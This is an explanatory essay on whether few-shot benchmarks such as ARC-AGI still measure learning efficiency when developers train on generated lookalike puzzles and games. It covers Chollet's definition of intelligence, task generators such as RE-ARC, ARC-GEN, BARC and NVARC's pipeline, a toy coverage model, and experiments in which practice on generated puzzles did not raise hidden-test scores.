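# Can few-shot benchmarks survive developers who generate lookalike training data?

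## What a few-shot benchmark measures and why practice can spoil it

A benchmark in AI research is a fixed set of problems used to score and compare systems. Most benchmarks test what a system can already do, such as translating a sentence or fixing a bug, but a few-shot benchmark tests how well it learns something new. The system gets a handful of worked examples of an unfamiliar task and must then solve a new case of the same task. If the task is unfamiliar to the system, a right answer is evidence that it worked out the rule from those few examples. Few-shot benchmarks are therefore meant to measure sample efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill.

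A prominent example is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, which François Chollet published in 2019 when he was an AI researcher at Google. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation he started with Mike Knoop, runs the benchmark and has added two harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. No AI system solved the first version until late 2024. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best competition entry had reached 91.25% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026. By then, developers had also learned to generate new ARC-style puzzles and train on them in bulk, so a high score could now come from fast learning, long practice, or both.

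### One puzzle and one game

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours for each cell. The test-taker first sees two or more demonstration pairs, usually about three. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that some unstated rule makes from it. The test-taker then sees a test input and has to produce the whole missing output grid. The current rules allow two attempts per test input, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition. The 2019 rules allowed three.

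In the outputs of one sample task from Chollet's founding paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), a diagonal line continues until it hits a red obstacle and then rebounds. No text explains the rule, so a person looks at the pairs, guesses it, checks the guess against each pair, and draws the answer for the test grid. The next task has a different rule, perhaps completing a symmetrical pattern, and what the person just learned about rebounding lines doesn't help. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the newest version, people need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

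The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world. They do assume what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as a sense of objects, simple geometry and small numbers, which children typically have before the age of four.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 write-up of one model's results, mentions a game code-named tu93, a sort of maze with guards and moving patrols. In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. At launch, AI systems learned from their prompt only that they were playing a game, that their goal was to win, and how to send their moves.

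The player has to find out everything else by trying things. When Astra played tu93 with the ability to run code, it first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added rules for combat, and then added a model of how the patrols move.

A game like this has no demonstration pairs. The player gains experience through its own moves, so ARC Prize counts them to measure action efficiency, which is how few moves a system needs to solve an unfamiliar environment compared with people. To score a level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline by the system's number of moves and squares the result, which penalizes slow learning steeply. If the human baseline is 10 moves and the AI system takes 100, the system earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level.

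### Chollet's argument that skill can be bought

Testing how well a system plays chess would be simpler, but Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at any one task reveals very little about intelligence, because a developer can give a system as much of that skill as they like.

A system can get its skill from priors, meaning knowledge it has before it starts on the task. A programmer who knows how the diagonal line behaves can write that rule into the software, which will then solve the puzzle without learning anything. Skill can also come from training data. Chollet's example is a hashtable, a lookup table that stores situations with the right responses. With enough stored situations the table performs well, but nobody would credit it with understanding, because it can't handle a situation unlike the ones it holds.

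Game-playing AI had already faced this problem. An early web page about the third version, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, lists problems with the Atari video games that researchers had long used as a test: agents could not generalise beyond pixels they had memorised, they relied on knowledge that humans had built in, and there was no true hidden test set.

Chollet therefore proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, across some range of tasks, once one has accounted for what the system started with and how much it saw. Schematically, each task contributes

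generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

provided that the system reaches the required level of skill. The three ingredients rest on algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. In words:

- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already holds before it begins.
- Experience is the share that it picks up, as relevant new information, while learning.
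- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing from the shortest program that fits the training examples. It is zero when fitting the examples is enough to pass the test, and it approaches one when the test demands far more than the examples contain.

The full formula then averages over ways of teaching each task and over all tasks in the range, giving more weight to tasks that matter more.

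Nobody can run this calculation on a commercial AI model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, and outsiders rarely know what went into a model's training. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a written dialogue about Chollet's similarly titled paper, goes further and remarks that they have never heard of anyone measuring generalisation at all. That is a fair complaint about the formula as a measuring tool, but the formula is more useful as a list of what a reader would have to know before taking a score as a sign of intelligence.

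Chollet could not calculate the fraction's denominator, which consists of priors and experience, so he designed ARC to limit both. The tasks draw only on Core Knowledge, which limits the priors, and each comes with a small, fixed number of examples, which limits the experience. He also aimed for tasks that would make it hard to generate more data artificially. Lookalike tasks, which resemble the benchmark's own without copying any of them, defeat that last aim.

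The paper also introduced developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. The definition includes the developer because a system can benefit from someone else's foresight even on a puzzle that is new to it. Suppose an engineer sees the rebounding line among the public examples, expects similar puzzles in the test, and adds a routine for lines that bounce. The test puzzle is new to the software, but the engineer has more or less anticipated it. Such anticipation is also the main reason for keeping some test items hidden from developers.

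### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems each solve 80 of the 100 tasks in a hidden test. The first has never seen a puzzle of this type and learns each rule from three demonstration pairs. The second gets the same three pairs but has also trained on a million lookalike tasks.

Suppose that 75 of the hidden tasks closely resemble some of the veteran's million practice tasks, and the veteran solves all 75. The other 25 follow rules it has not practised, and it solves 5 of them, for a total of 80. The newcomer has practised nothing, so it has to work out all 100 rules during the test, and it solves 80. Both score 80% on the leaderboard, even though the newcomer solves 80% of the tasks that require it to learn during the test and the veteran solves only 20%.

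The veteran's score has another possible explanation, which is more favorable. Practice on a million varied puzzles may have taught it to find rules in general, so that it would also solve 80% of puzzles unlike any in its training. The score can't show which explanation is right, or even distinguish the veteran from the newcomer, because it only counts correct answers.

Chollet's fraction distinguishes the newcomer from the practised veteran, at least in theory. In an invented example of a single task, the generalisation difficulty is 0.8 for both, since both see the same three pairs, and both draw 0.1 of the solution from those pairs. The newcomer starts with 0.3 of the solution, in the form of general notions about objects and lines, and the veteran starts with 0.8. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of the other two numbers gives 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2.0 for the newcomer and 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about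 0.9, for the veteran.

This treats the million practice tasks as priors, not experience, which is how recent work tends to use the words. ARC Prize defines prior knowledge as what an entity brings to a task before being introduced to it. *PotARCin* (2026), a study of whether systems that solve ARC tasks can reuse the rules they find, counts only the demonstrations as experience. The strictest wording is in *ARC-GEN* (2025), which presents a program that generates new tasks. There, acquiring a skill means inferring the rule from the examples "alone", which the veteran does not do.

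Tasks from a different distribution would tell the systems apart. A benchmark's task distribution is the range of tasks it draws on and how often each kind appears. Test tasks are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. More hidden tasks of the familiar kind would leave the systems tied at 80%. On out-of-distribution tasks, the newcomer and the generally skilled veteran should keep most of their score, while the veteran that relied on resemblance to its training tasks should fall towards 20%.

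Real systems also differ widely in how much they have seen. Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small neural network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from ARC's own puzzles, including the demonstration pairs of the evaluation tasks but not their test answers, and scored 44% on the public evaluation set. CompressARC, a still smaller network that Chollet and colleagues discuss, trains only on the puzzle it is solving and scores 20% on the evaluation set. The percentages alone don't show which network is more sample-efficient, because Vakde's had, by his count, about a thousand puzzles to learn from. Vakde considers the benchmark still open as a test of data efficiency if large language models and "approaches that use tons of synthetic data" are excluded.

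### Four kinds of preparation

A developer can prepare a system for a test in ways ranging from training it on the answers to training it broadly. Four of these ways need separate names, and the rebounding line can serve as the hidden test item for all four.

| Preparation | What the training data contains | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the test items | The exact puzzle with its answer | Yes |
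| Seeing paraphrases | The same puzzle on its side, or with a green obstacle | Yes, as a close copy |
| Practising on lookalike tasks | Many other grid puzzles about lines, obstacles and symmetry, none of them copied from the test | Disputed |
| Broad practice in reasoning | Mathematics, programming, logic | No |

Contamination usually means that a model's training data contains test items or close copies of them. A model that has seen a test item can recall the answer without having to learn anything.

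Paraphrases have much the same effect and are harder to catch, because a search for the exact item will miss them. Grid puzzles are especially easy to disguise. A grid has eight orientations, including rotations and mirror images, and ten colours can be reassigned in 3,628,800 ways. One puzzle can therefore have as many as 29 million versions that look different but follow the same rule.

At the other end, hardly anyone objects to broad practice in reasoning. If a model gets better at ARC because it was trained on a lot of mathematics, it has applied an ability to unfamiliar problems, which is what the benchmark should reward.

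Training on lookalike puzzles can spoil a few-shot benchmark even if no test item has leaked. If a hidden item is meant to make a system discover that a line bounces off an obstacle, a million generated puzzles may well include some that use the same rule, and a system trained on them has already practiced it. Hiding the test does not prevent this, because the developer can tell from the public examples what sort of puzzle to make.

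The terminology is not settled either. The ARC-AGI-3 report uses "task-specific overfitting" for preparing a system with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on those same games. It uses "domain-specific overfitting" for building a system to play ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training it on many synthetic lookalikes. Chollet and colleagues write of "new forms of benchmark contamination", but when they describe the effect they put "overfit" in quotation marks and add that it may be accidental. Their own competition gave its 2025 first prize to NVARC, a team from the chipmaker NVIDIA whose entry made heavy use of synthetic data. The foundation can defend both the warning and the award, since a prize for open research and a leaderboard meant to track general intelligence serve different ends. Still, calling lookalike training "contamination" does not settle whether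 it is a problem.

### The case against practice on lookalikes, and the case for it

Some people think that practice defeats the purpose of the test. Chollet and colleagues say ARC's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of its tasks in advance. The ARC-AGI-3 report argues that millions of generated tasks can cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that a model has little or no need to adapt during the test. The model then works like a more flexible version of Chollet's hashtable, since it can solve a puzzle by having stored a sufficiently similar one. The score therefore reflects how well the developer guessed what would be on the test. ARC Prize makes the same point about knowledge that developers build in by hand, which makes the result a measure of "the developer's cleverness".

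Practice also makes comparisons with people less reliable. ARC Prize wants to measure systems that, like a person walking into the testing centre, have no prior knowledge of ARC-AGI-3. If a system has trained on similar tasks and the person has not, equal scores don't show that they learn equally fast.

The opposing view is that developers shouldn't be faulted for practising, since the benchmark came with training material. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* describes the 400 public training tasks as "a playground to train your system". An untrained network needs such material because it has none of a child's years of experience with objects, edges and collisions, and must get its Core Knowledge from somewhere.

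Learning from such a set need not be shallow either. Every ARC task has its own rule, so a system that does well on new tasks after studying old ones has generalised at least that far. Vakde calls ARC a "metalearning" benchmark, meaning that a system can use many tasks to learn how to learn the next. On this view, lookalikes are more training of the same kind and may teach the general skill of finding rules. Chollet and colleagues, though critics, partly agree. They say that reasoning models represent genuine progress and can adapt to tasks somewhat removed from the knowledge they gained in training.

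The argument for training on public tasks seems sound for the original 400. With so few examples and a new rule each time, a system must still do most of the work during the test. The argument weakens as the number of tasks grows, because at a million it is no longer clear that anything in the test is new. The argument against practice also has a weakness, because it relies on some notion of an unprepared system. A large commercial model trained on much of what people have written hardly fits that description, even if its developer never generated a puzzle.

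Much of the disagreement can therefore be tested by experiment. Practice on lookalikes has built something general if the system also improves on unfamiliar tasks of a very different kind. If the system improves only on grids that resemble its training grids, the developer has used training data to raise the score without making the system more general, as Chollet described.

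## How lookalike tasks are generated

Making the original ARC puzzles by hand took several months, according to *ARC-GEN*. A developer who wants a million puzzles for training needs a faster method, usually a task generator, which is a program that produces new tasks and their answers.

Such a program is often easier to write than one that solves the puzzles, because its author writes the rule into it and it doesn't have to work out the rule from examples. To make a rebounding-line puzzle, for instance, it can pick a grid size, place a red obstacle and draw a line that bounces off it. The finished drawing is the output grid, and erasing all but the first few cells of the line gives the input grid.

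However long this program runs, though, it will only produce puzzles about rebounding lines. Each of ARC's hidden tasks follows its own rule, so a developer who hopes to anticipate them needs new rules as well as new examples. Published counts of "tasks" or "samples" often don't separate the two, even though a million examples can come from 400 rules or from 100,000.

### More examples of a known rule

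*Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents RE-ARC, a set of 400 generators, one for each public training task of ARC-AGI-1. For each task, Hodel started from the few official examples and his own reading of the rule behind them. He then looked for everything the rule leaves open, such as the size of the grid or the number, shape and colour of the objects, and wrote code that picks each of these at random. If every official example contains three objects but the rule would work with any number, his generator will sometimes draw one object and sometimes many. The median generator is 40 lines long, and each can produce at least 10,000 different examples.

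Hodel also wrote a verifier for each task, a program that calculates the correct output from the input grid alone. A generator often draws both grids together and can use its record of where it put each object, while the verifier has to find the objects in the grid. RE-ARC keeps an example only if the verifier's output matches the generator's. For the median task, it can produce about 1,000 verified examples per second.

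This check catches programming errors but not a misreading of the rule, because Hodel wrote both programs from the same reading. Three examples rarely determine a rule completely. If the official pairs only show a line bouncing off red obstacles, a solver can't tell whether it would also bounce off green ones or off the edge of the grid. Hodel acknowledges that the true rule of a task is not well defined. He aimed for examples that most people could solve within three guesses after seeing only the official ones, but he does not guarantee that they can.

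*ARC-GEN*, by Michael Moffitt of Google, covers the same 400 tasks but stays much closer to the originals. In one task, three pink rectangles lie on a cyan background of 15 by 15 cells, and the output gives each rectangle a green border and fills its holes with yellow. RE-ARC varies the number of rectangles, the colours and the size of the grid, while ARC-GEN by default keeps these fixed and varies only the position and size of the rectangles and their holes.

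Moffitt checked each generator by working out by hand the settings that make it reproduce every official example exactly. A generator that could draw only solid rectangles would fail, because some of the official rectangles have holes. He built ARC-GEN for a contest to write the shortest programs that solve ARC puzzles. Some entrants might have stored the known answers in their code, so he tested every program on hundreds of new examples per task. Generators like these can therefore expose memorised answers as well as help developers practise for a benchmark.

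*TraceViT* (2026) reports that ARC-GEN has since grown to 900 tasks, including 500 from ARC-AGI-2. *TraceViT* also rewrote some of the programs to output the intermediate steps of each puzzle, so a model can learn from worked solutions as well as answers.

Coding agents can now do most of this work. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues extended RE-ARC to the 1,000 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2. Hodel's generators already covered 391 of them, and the team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the other 609. For each task, the agent inferred the rule from the official examples and wrote a verifier and a generator. The verifier had to reproduce every official pair, and the generator normally had to produce 1,000 different examples that the verifier accepted. The agent also compared pictures of the new examples with the official ones, and revised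 its code until every check passed.

Human reviewers then found 19 tasks that needed correcting, and an audit with a different company's model, Claude Opus 5, led to seven more corrections. In total, 26 tasks, or about 4%, were faulty. Most of the first 19 had small problems, such as a poor range of colours, and only two had the wrong rule. The audit flagged 22 of the 609 new tasks for review, compared with 27 of Hodel's 400. The comparison somewhat favours the agent, because people had already corrected its work once. Still, it suggests that people no longer need to write generators by hand.

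### New rules

In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) used language models to invent new rules. Their project, BARC, started with 100 human-written programs, called seeds, each for one ARC training task. A seed contains a description of the puzzle in plain English, a function that generates random input grids, and a function that turns an input grid into the output grid.

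To create new puzzles, a language model first reads several of the seeds' descriptions and writes new ones in the same style. For example, it might combine a line that stops at an obstacle with a repeating pattern to describe a repeating pattern that stops at an obstacle. For each new description, the software finds the seeds with the most similar descriptions, and a language model uses those seeds as examples to write the new puzzle's two functions. Running the functions produces the grids.

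Li and colleagues filtered the results automatically. They kept a puzzle only if:

- both functions ran and produced at least four examples
- the same input always gave the same output
- no grid was larger than 30 by 30
- the rule still worked when they renumbered the colours, which rules out puzzles that do arithmetic on colour codes
- at least some outputs differed from their inputs.

The program that computes the answers also defines the rule, so the answers always follow it. But the program may not do what the description says, and none of these filters tests whether a solver could work out the rule from the examples.

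The team later ran its models on the training tasks, found 60 on which the models still did poorly, and wrote 60 more seeds. It generated 200,000 new puzzles from the resulting 160 seeds. A larger collection of 400,000 also includes the project's earlier puzzles and 100,000 examples from RE-ARC, so some of its puzzles use known rules.

NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition, did even more of the work before the test. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026), an entry had twelve hours on four modest graphics cards, without internet access, to solve 240 tasks. Long chains of reasoning didn't fit within those limits. NVIDIA says the team therefore did the complex reasoning while making the data, and trained small models that only had to recognise and adapt patterns during the test.

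According to NVIDIA's announcement, the pipeline relied mainly on generating puzzles in stages, breaking puzzles into concepts, and using a succession of stronger open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. NVARC's code repository contains the scripts and prompts and links to a dataset of the generated text from which the team built its puzzles. The puzzles were therefore described in words before they were turned into grids, as in BARC. The team mixed these puzzles with RE-ARC and two smaller collections of ARC-style tasks.

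The announcement does not give the number of puzzles, the filters or the cost. Nguyen and Trinh put the training set at 3.26 million augmented samples, which can include the same puzzle many times with its colours swapped or its grids rotated. If each puzzle appeared in 32 versions, for example, the set would contain about 100,000 distinct puzzles.

Similarly, the widely quoted cost of NVARC's entry, which Chollet and colleagues report as $0.20 per task, covers only running the finished solver. It excludes the earlier cost of generating the puzzles and training on them, which were most of what made the entry work. The figure therefore understates the cost of solving an unfamiliar puzzle.

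Developers can also produce new rules without a language model. Nguyen and Trinh assembled theirs from interchangeable parts. In the simplest version, a rule selects one object in the grid, reshapes it and draws the result. Combining 50 ways to select, 48 ways to reshape, 27 ways to draw and two definitions of when cells are connected gives 129,600 possible rules. The collection also includes more complicated families, such as rules about rays and walls or about repairing a symmetrical pattern. It contains 12,000 rules and 95,993 tasks. Building the rules took about 56 hours on 14 CPU workers, with no graphics card.

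The *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which, despite its name, describes a solver, reports more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks. The task generator draws on symmetry, paths across the grid and cellular automata, in which every cell changes according to its neighbours.

### Letting the model make its own practice

The methods so far produce puzzles with answers. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, benefits more from examples of good reasoning, but people rarely write those down. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how developers can generate these examples. A developer asks a model to create new tasks and solve them, checks the solutions with a reliable verifier, trains the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeats the process.

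Suppose the model writes a program for a new rule in which a line changes colour whenever it hits an obstacle. Running the program gives four pairs of grids. The developer hides the last output and has the model attempt the puzzle 16 times. Five attempts match the hidden grid exactly. The developer trains the model only on the reasoning in those five, which makes similar reasoning more likely. After many rounds, the model can solve harder puzzles, and these supply the training data for the next rounds.

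The whole process takes few resources because answers are easy to check. For a grid puzzle, a computer compares at most 900 cells with an answer key, which the program that defines the rule has already computed. A computer can also check programming tasks that come with tests. For essays, someone would have to read every attempt, or the developer would have to trust another model's opinion. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that a loop with automatic checking can scale to millions of tasks.

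Nguyen and Trinh carried out the second half of this loop on a small scale. They had an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, attempt puzzles with known outputs, then trained it on 1,036 of its own reasoning traces. They used only traces that ended in the right grid and removed those in which the model repeated itself or gave up.

How well the loop works depends on what the verifier can check. If the developer has no answer key, the next best check is to have the model write a program for the rule and see whether it reproduces the demonstration pairs. This check is weaker than an answer key. Li and colleagues found that about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations gave the wrong answer on the test input. Even a perfect answer key checks only the final grid, so a model can also learn from bad reasoning that produced the correct grid.

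The loop also favours puzzles the model can almost solve already. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail, there is no successful reasoning to train on, and the developer can't tell whether the puzzle was too hard or had no discoverable rule. These puzzles drop out of the training data, even though the model has most to learn from the solvable ones.

NVIDIA has prepared ARC puzzles for a closely related method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and an automatic score reinforces the attempts that work. Its published dataset, *Nemotron RL ARC AGI v1*, presents the puzzles as tasks to solve by writing Python code, and the records have fields for rotated and recoloured versions. ARC Prize believes that leading models have trained on dense sets of ARC-like tasks, intentionally or not, but it infers this from the models' behaviour, not from training records.

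### Generating games

ARC-AGI-3's games already have much of what reinforcement learning needs. Each game detects when the player completes a level, so nobody has to prepare an answer key.

Moving the walls of a maze creates another level of a known game, much as RE-ARC creates another example of a known rule. To train a system for hidden games, developers need games with different mechanics and goals.

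ARC Prize's account of how it made its own games shows which parts of the work a developer could automate. The foundation set up a small game studio, where each designer usually had three or four games in progress. A designer wrote a description of a game for colleagues to review, then built a prototype, tested it within the team, and gave it to outside players. The studio found that coming up with ideas was often harder than programming them.

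Much of the quality control, by contrast, was automatic. Software played the games at random for up to a million steps to look for crashes and to check that nobody could win the later levels by luck. At the studio's target speed of at least 1,000 frames per second, a million steps take no more than about 17 minutes. Another program mapped out the situations a player can reach and estimated how likely random play was to win. The studio set the threshold at one win in 10,000 attempts but allowed easier introductory levels.

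The studio also tested for near-duplicates. It considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

A developer making practice games could copy all these checks and have a coding agent write the games, as Zhao and colleagues did for puzzle generators. The developer would mainly lack original ideas and human players. ARC Prize had ten people try each game and considered only games that at least two of them finished. Practice games don't have to meet that standard. It may be enough that a search program can find a way to win, even if a person would find the game baffling.

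*ARC-GEN* predicted in 2025 that generators would also be critical to ARC-AGI-3, but would have to be much more complicated. The *ARC-AGI-3* report notes that building training environments with reliable checks is also expensive, as AI companies have found with programming. Whether a company would pay for ARC-style games depends on what a high score is worth to it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all published ARC scores with their models in 2025, as Chollet and colleagues point out, so the score has at least some commercial value.

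### How unlimited the supply really is

Developers can now generate practically any number of ARC-style examples of known rules, though Chollet had hoped such data would be hard to generate. The supply of useful new rules is more limited.

Many rules that look new do the same thing as another rule. Nguyen and Trinh generated 89,600 candidate rules, each with a different program, for the second and larger part of their collection. They then ran each rule on a fixed set of test inputs and compared the results.

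| What happened to the candidate rule | Number |
|---|---|
| Matched an earlier rule after rotation or mirroring | 29,423 |
| Matched an earlier rule exactly | 5,705 |
| Differed from an earlier rule on only one or two test inputs | 413 |
| Worked on too few of the test inputs | 16,957 |
| Accepted as new | 37,102 |

Almost half of the candidate rules that worked on enough inputs repeated one already in the collection. The test for repeats only detects rules that behave alike. A line that bounces off red obstacles and a line that bounces off the largest obstacle would count as two different rules, but a model that has practised one has learned most of the other.

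A new rule also needs examples that reveal it. One of BARC's seeds swaps eight colours in pairs, such as green with yellow and blue with grey. Its generator fills three columns with random colours. With three demonstrations, the solver sees nine columns, and any given colour is missing from all nine about 30% of the time. A solver who notices that the colours swap in pairs can fill some of the gaps, but both colours of any given pair are missing about 7.5% of the time, and then the solver can only guess. Someone making the puzzle by hand would choose better examples.

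Nguyen and Trinh tried to prevent this. They accepted a task only if its examples ruled out up to eight of the most similar rules, as well as every rule that differed in a single component. They also rejected any task that could be solved by one of 12 simple shortcuts, such as cropping the grid or copying an earlier output. About 29% of the rules they tried at this stage never produced a task that passed. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that ARC-TGI, another collection of generators, also rejects ambiguous examples.

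Mistakes are common even in programs that people write. *ARC-GEN* reports that nearly a third of BARC's seeds produce incorrect results. Moffitt also ran BARC's solutions for 108 tasks on the examples from RE-ARC, and the solutions passed for only four tasks. Most of those failures probably reflect a different reading of the rule. RE-ARC's examples vary far more than the official ones, and BARC's solutions weren't written for that variety. Zhao and colleagues also found errors in 12 of the 609 official tasks they worked on.

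People can check only a small fraction of what a generator produces. *PotARCin* reports that a person inspected at least 50 generated examples for each of its tasks. Spending just 30 seconds on each of a million different tasks would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

A generated task can also be correct without resembling the test tasks. The output grid has the same shape as the input in about 70% of pairs in ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks, but in only 10% of pairs in Nguyen and Trinh's collection. The collection's inputs are also about twice as large and always contain exactly six colours. Adding these tasks to training did not improve on Nguyen and Trinh's best model trained on real tasks. However, they started from a model already trained on NVARC's synthetic puzzles, so there may have been little left to gain.

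Generators that write code also underrepresent some kinds of puzzles. Li and colleagues found that their models beat people on the puzzles people find hardest but did worse than people on the easiest ones. They suspect that some ideas are simple to program but hard for people to see, while others are obvious to people but awkward to express in code. A generator that writes short Python programs will produce many puzzles of the first kind and few of the second.

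Li and colleagues argue that their real training data is the 160 seeds, and that the 400,000 puzzles are only a way of working through what the seeds contain. On that view, BARC learns from few examples but uses a lot of computing power. They found that generating more puzzles from the same seeds kept improving the results, while writing more seeds soon made little difference. Their explanation is that each seed introduces a few basic concepts, and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones.

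If that is right, ARC's hidden rules may be new combinations of a fairly small set of ideas, and a generator doesn't need to be very original to get close to them. But the training data can't come from the seeds alone. When the team had GPT-4 write the puzzle descriptions instead of the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the combined system's score on the public validation tasks rose from 19.5% to 26.5%, with the same number of generated puzzles. The seeds had not improved, so the gain must have come from what GPT-4 added, and GPT-4 had learned from far more than 160 examples.

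## How far practice on lookalikes raises scores

A developer who trains a system on generated puzzles hopes that some of them will use the same rules as the hidden test. A rough calculation shows when this should raise scores, and experiments show how much of that gain developers actually get.

### A toy model of coverage

The numbers in this calculation are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that a test task uses rule i with probability pᵢ, and that each task from the generator uses it with probability qᵢ. The chance that n generated tasks all miss this rule is (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ. Averaging over the test gives the expected share of test tasks whose rule the system has never practised:

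Σ pᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ⁿ

If a test and a generator both draw from the same 1,000 rules, all equally likely, 3,000 generated tasks leave about 5% of the test unpractised. If the generator can't produce 100 of those rules, perhaps because its programs never draw an output larger than the input, it covers the other 900 slightly faster, but generating more tasks won't cover the 100 it can't produce.

| Generated tasks | Unpractised, if the generator can make every rule | Unpractised, if it can't make 100 of them |
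|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 40% |
| 3,000 | 5% | 13% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% | 10% |

The share never falls below 10%, however long the second generator runs. To get it lower, the developer needs a different generator.

A generator can also use some rules far more often than others. If half of the 1,000 rules make up 99% of its output and the other half share the remaining 1%, 3,000 tasks leave about 47% of the test unpractised. Reducing that to 5% takes about 115,000 tasks, which may be one reason developers generate puzzles by the hundred thousand.

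In the model, a system masters a rule after encountering it once and fails on every other rule. In practice, a neural network usually needs many examples to learn a rule, so the model overestimates performance on the rules in the training data. It also underestimates performance on other rules, because a system can learn the parts of a rule and recombine them.

The simplest rules in Nguyen and Trinh's collection combine just 127 parts in 129,600 possible ways. A random sample of 1,000 rules covers less than 1% of them, but each of the 50 ways of selecting an object appears about 20 times. A system that learned the parts and how they fit together from that sample could in principle solve the other 99%.

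Vakde believes that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's evaluation set also appears in its training set. If he is right, a few hundred real puzzles already cover the concepts a system needs, and a system that fails on the hidden puzzles has trouble combining those concepts.

This kind of learner is also limited by what its training data leaves out, in this case parts rather than rules. Nguyen and Trinh's collection contains no output grid larger than its input, whereas 8.6% of the pairs in ARC-AGI-2's training tasks and 3.4% in its public evaluation tasks have one. The collection's rules also refer to colours only by their role in a puzzle, so a system can't learn from them that a particular colour has a meaning of its own.

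### Early experiments with games and picture puzzles

Researchers measured the effect of practice on generated tasks before anyone did so at scale for ARC. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates every level and the player must reach a coin at the far end. They trained some agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and one agent on a practically unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels.

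Test scores rose with the number of training levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000. The agent with unlimited levels did best.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark and extended the experiment to 16 games. The curves had a similar shape, and in some games agents had to practise on as many as 10,000 levels before they did about as well on new levels as on practised ones.

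In both experiments, however, the same generator produced the training and test levels. A good test score therefore shows that an agent trained on 16,000 levels of CoinRun can handle new arrangements of familiar platforms and obstacles. Such a test is more like RE-ARC's extra examples of known rules than ARC's hidden tasks, each of which has its own rule.

*Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018) by Barrett, Hill and colleagues tested how well neural networks solve puzzles outside their training distribution. It used generated picture puzzles like those in IQ tests. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid of panels with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing panel from eight options, so guessing scores 12.5% on average.

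After training on 1.2 million questions, the best network got 62.6% right on new questions from the same distribution. In another version of the experiment, the network trained on only the lower half of the range of sizes and shades and was tested on the upper half. It got 17.2% right, barely better than guessing, even though the underlying rules hadn't changed. When the test values lay between the training values instead of beyond them, the network scored about as well as on the original test.

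This result is strong evidence against the idea that enough practice tasks teach general reasoning. But the network was small by current standards and could not adapt to a puzzle during the test, so the result doesn't establish how practice affects later systems.

Results for language models were more encouraging in 2024, when Li and colleagues' BARC kept improving as it trained on more generated puzzles. Its best combination of models scored about 57% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, close to the average person's 60%. The generated puzzles account for only part of the gain, because some came from test-time training, which updates a model's weights on a task's few examples during the test.

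### Better at the generator, no better at the test

Nguyen and Trinh reported the most informative recent measurements, from 189 runs on ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks. These tasks are hidden from the public, but ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models over the internet.

In some experiments, Nguyen and Trinh started from the model that NVARC released after winning the 2025 competition. It has four billion parameters and had already been trained on 3.26 million samples from 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic. They trained it further on a curriculum of 36,000 tasks generated by 72 short programs, plus 1,090 real tasks. This took 48 hours on one graphics card.

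The model solved 14 of 240 new puzzles from those programs before the curriculum and 148 afterwards, a rise from 5.8% to 61.7%. On 47 test inputs from real ARC-AGI-2 tasks, it went from 9 correct to 8. That sample is too small to rule out a modest gain or loss, but a gain nearly as large as the one on the generated puzzles would have been hard to miss.

The hidden tasks gave no sign of a gain either. This table lists what happened to NVARC's model after different kinds of further training:

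| Further training | Runs | Average semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 28.96% |
| Real tasks only | 22 | 31.72% |
| Real tasks, then a mix with 25% generated tasks | 1 | 29.31% |
| Real tasks and 95,993 generated tasks | 1 | 28.61% |
| A mix with 86% generated tasks | 1 | 28.47% |
| Real tasks and 5,580 generated tasks | 1 | 28.06% |
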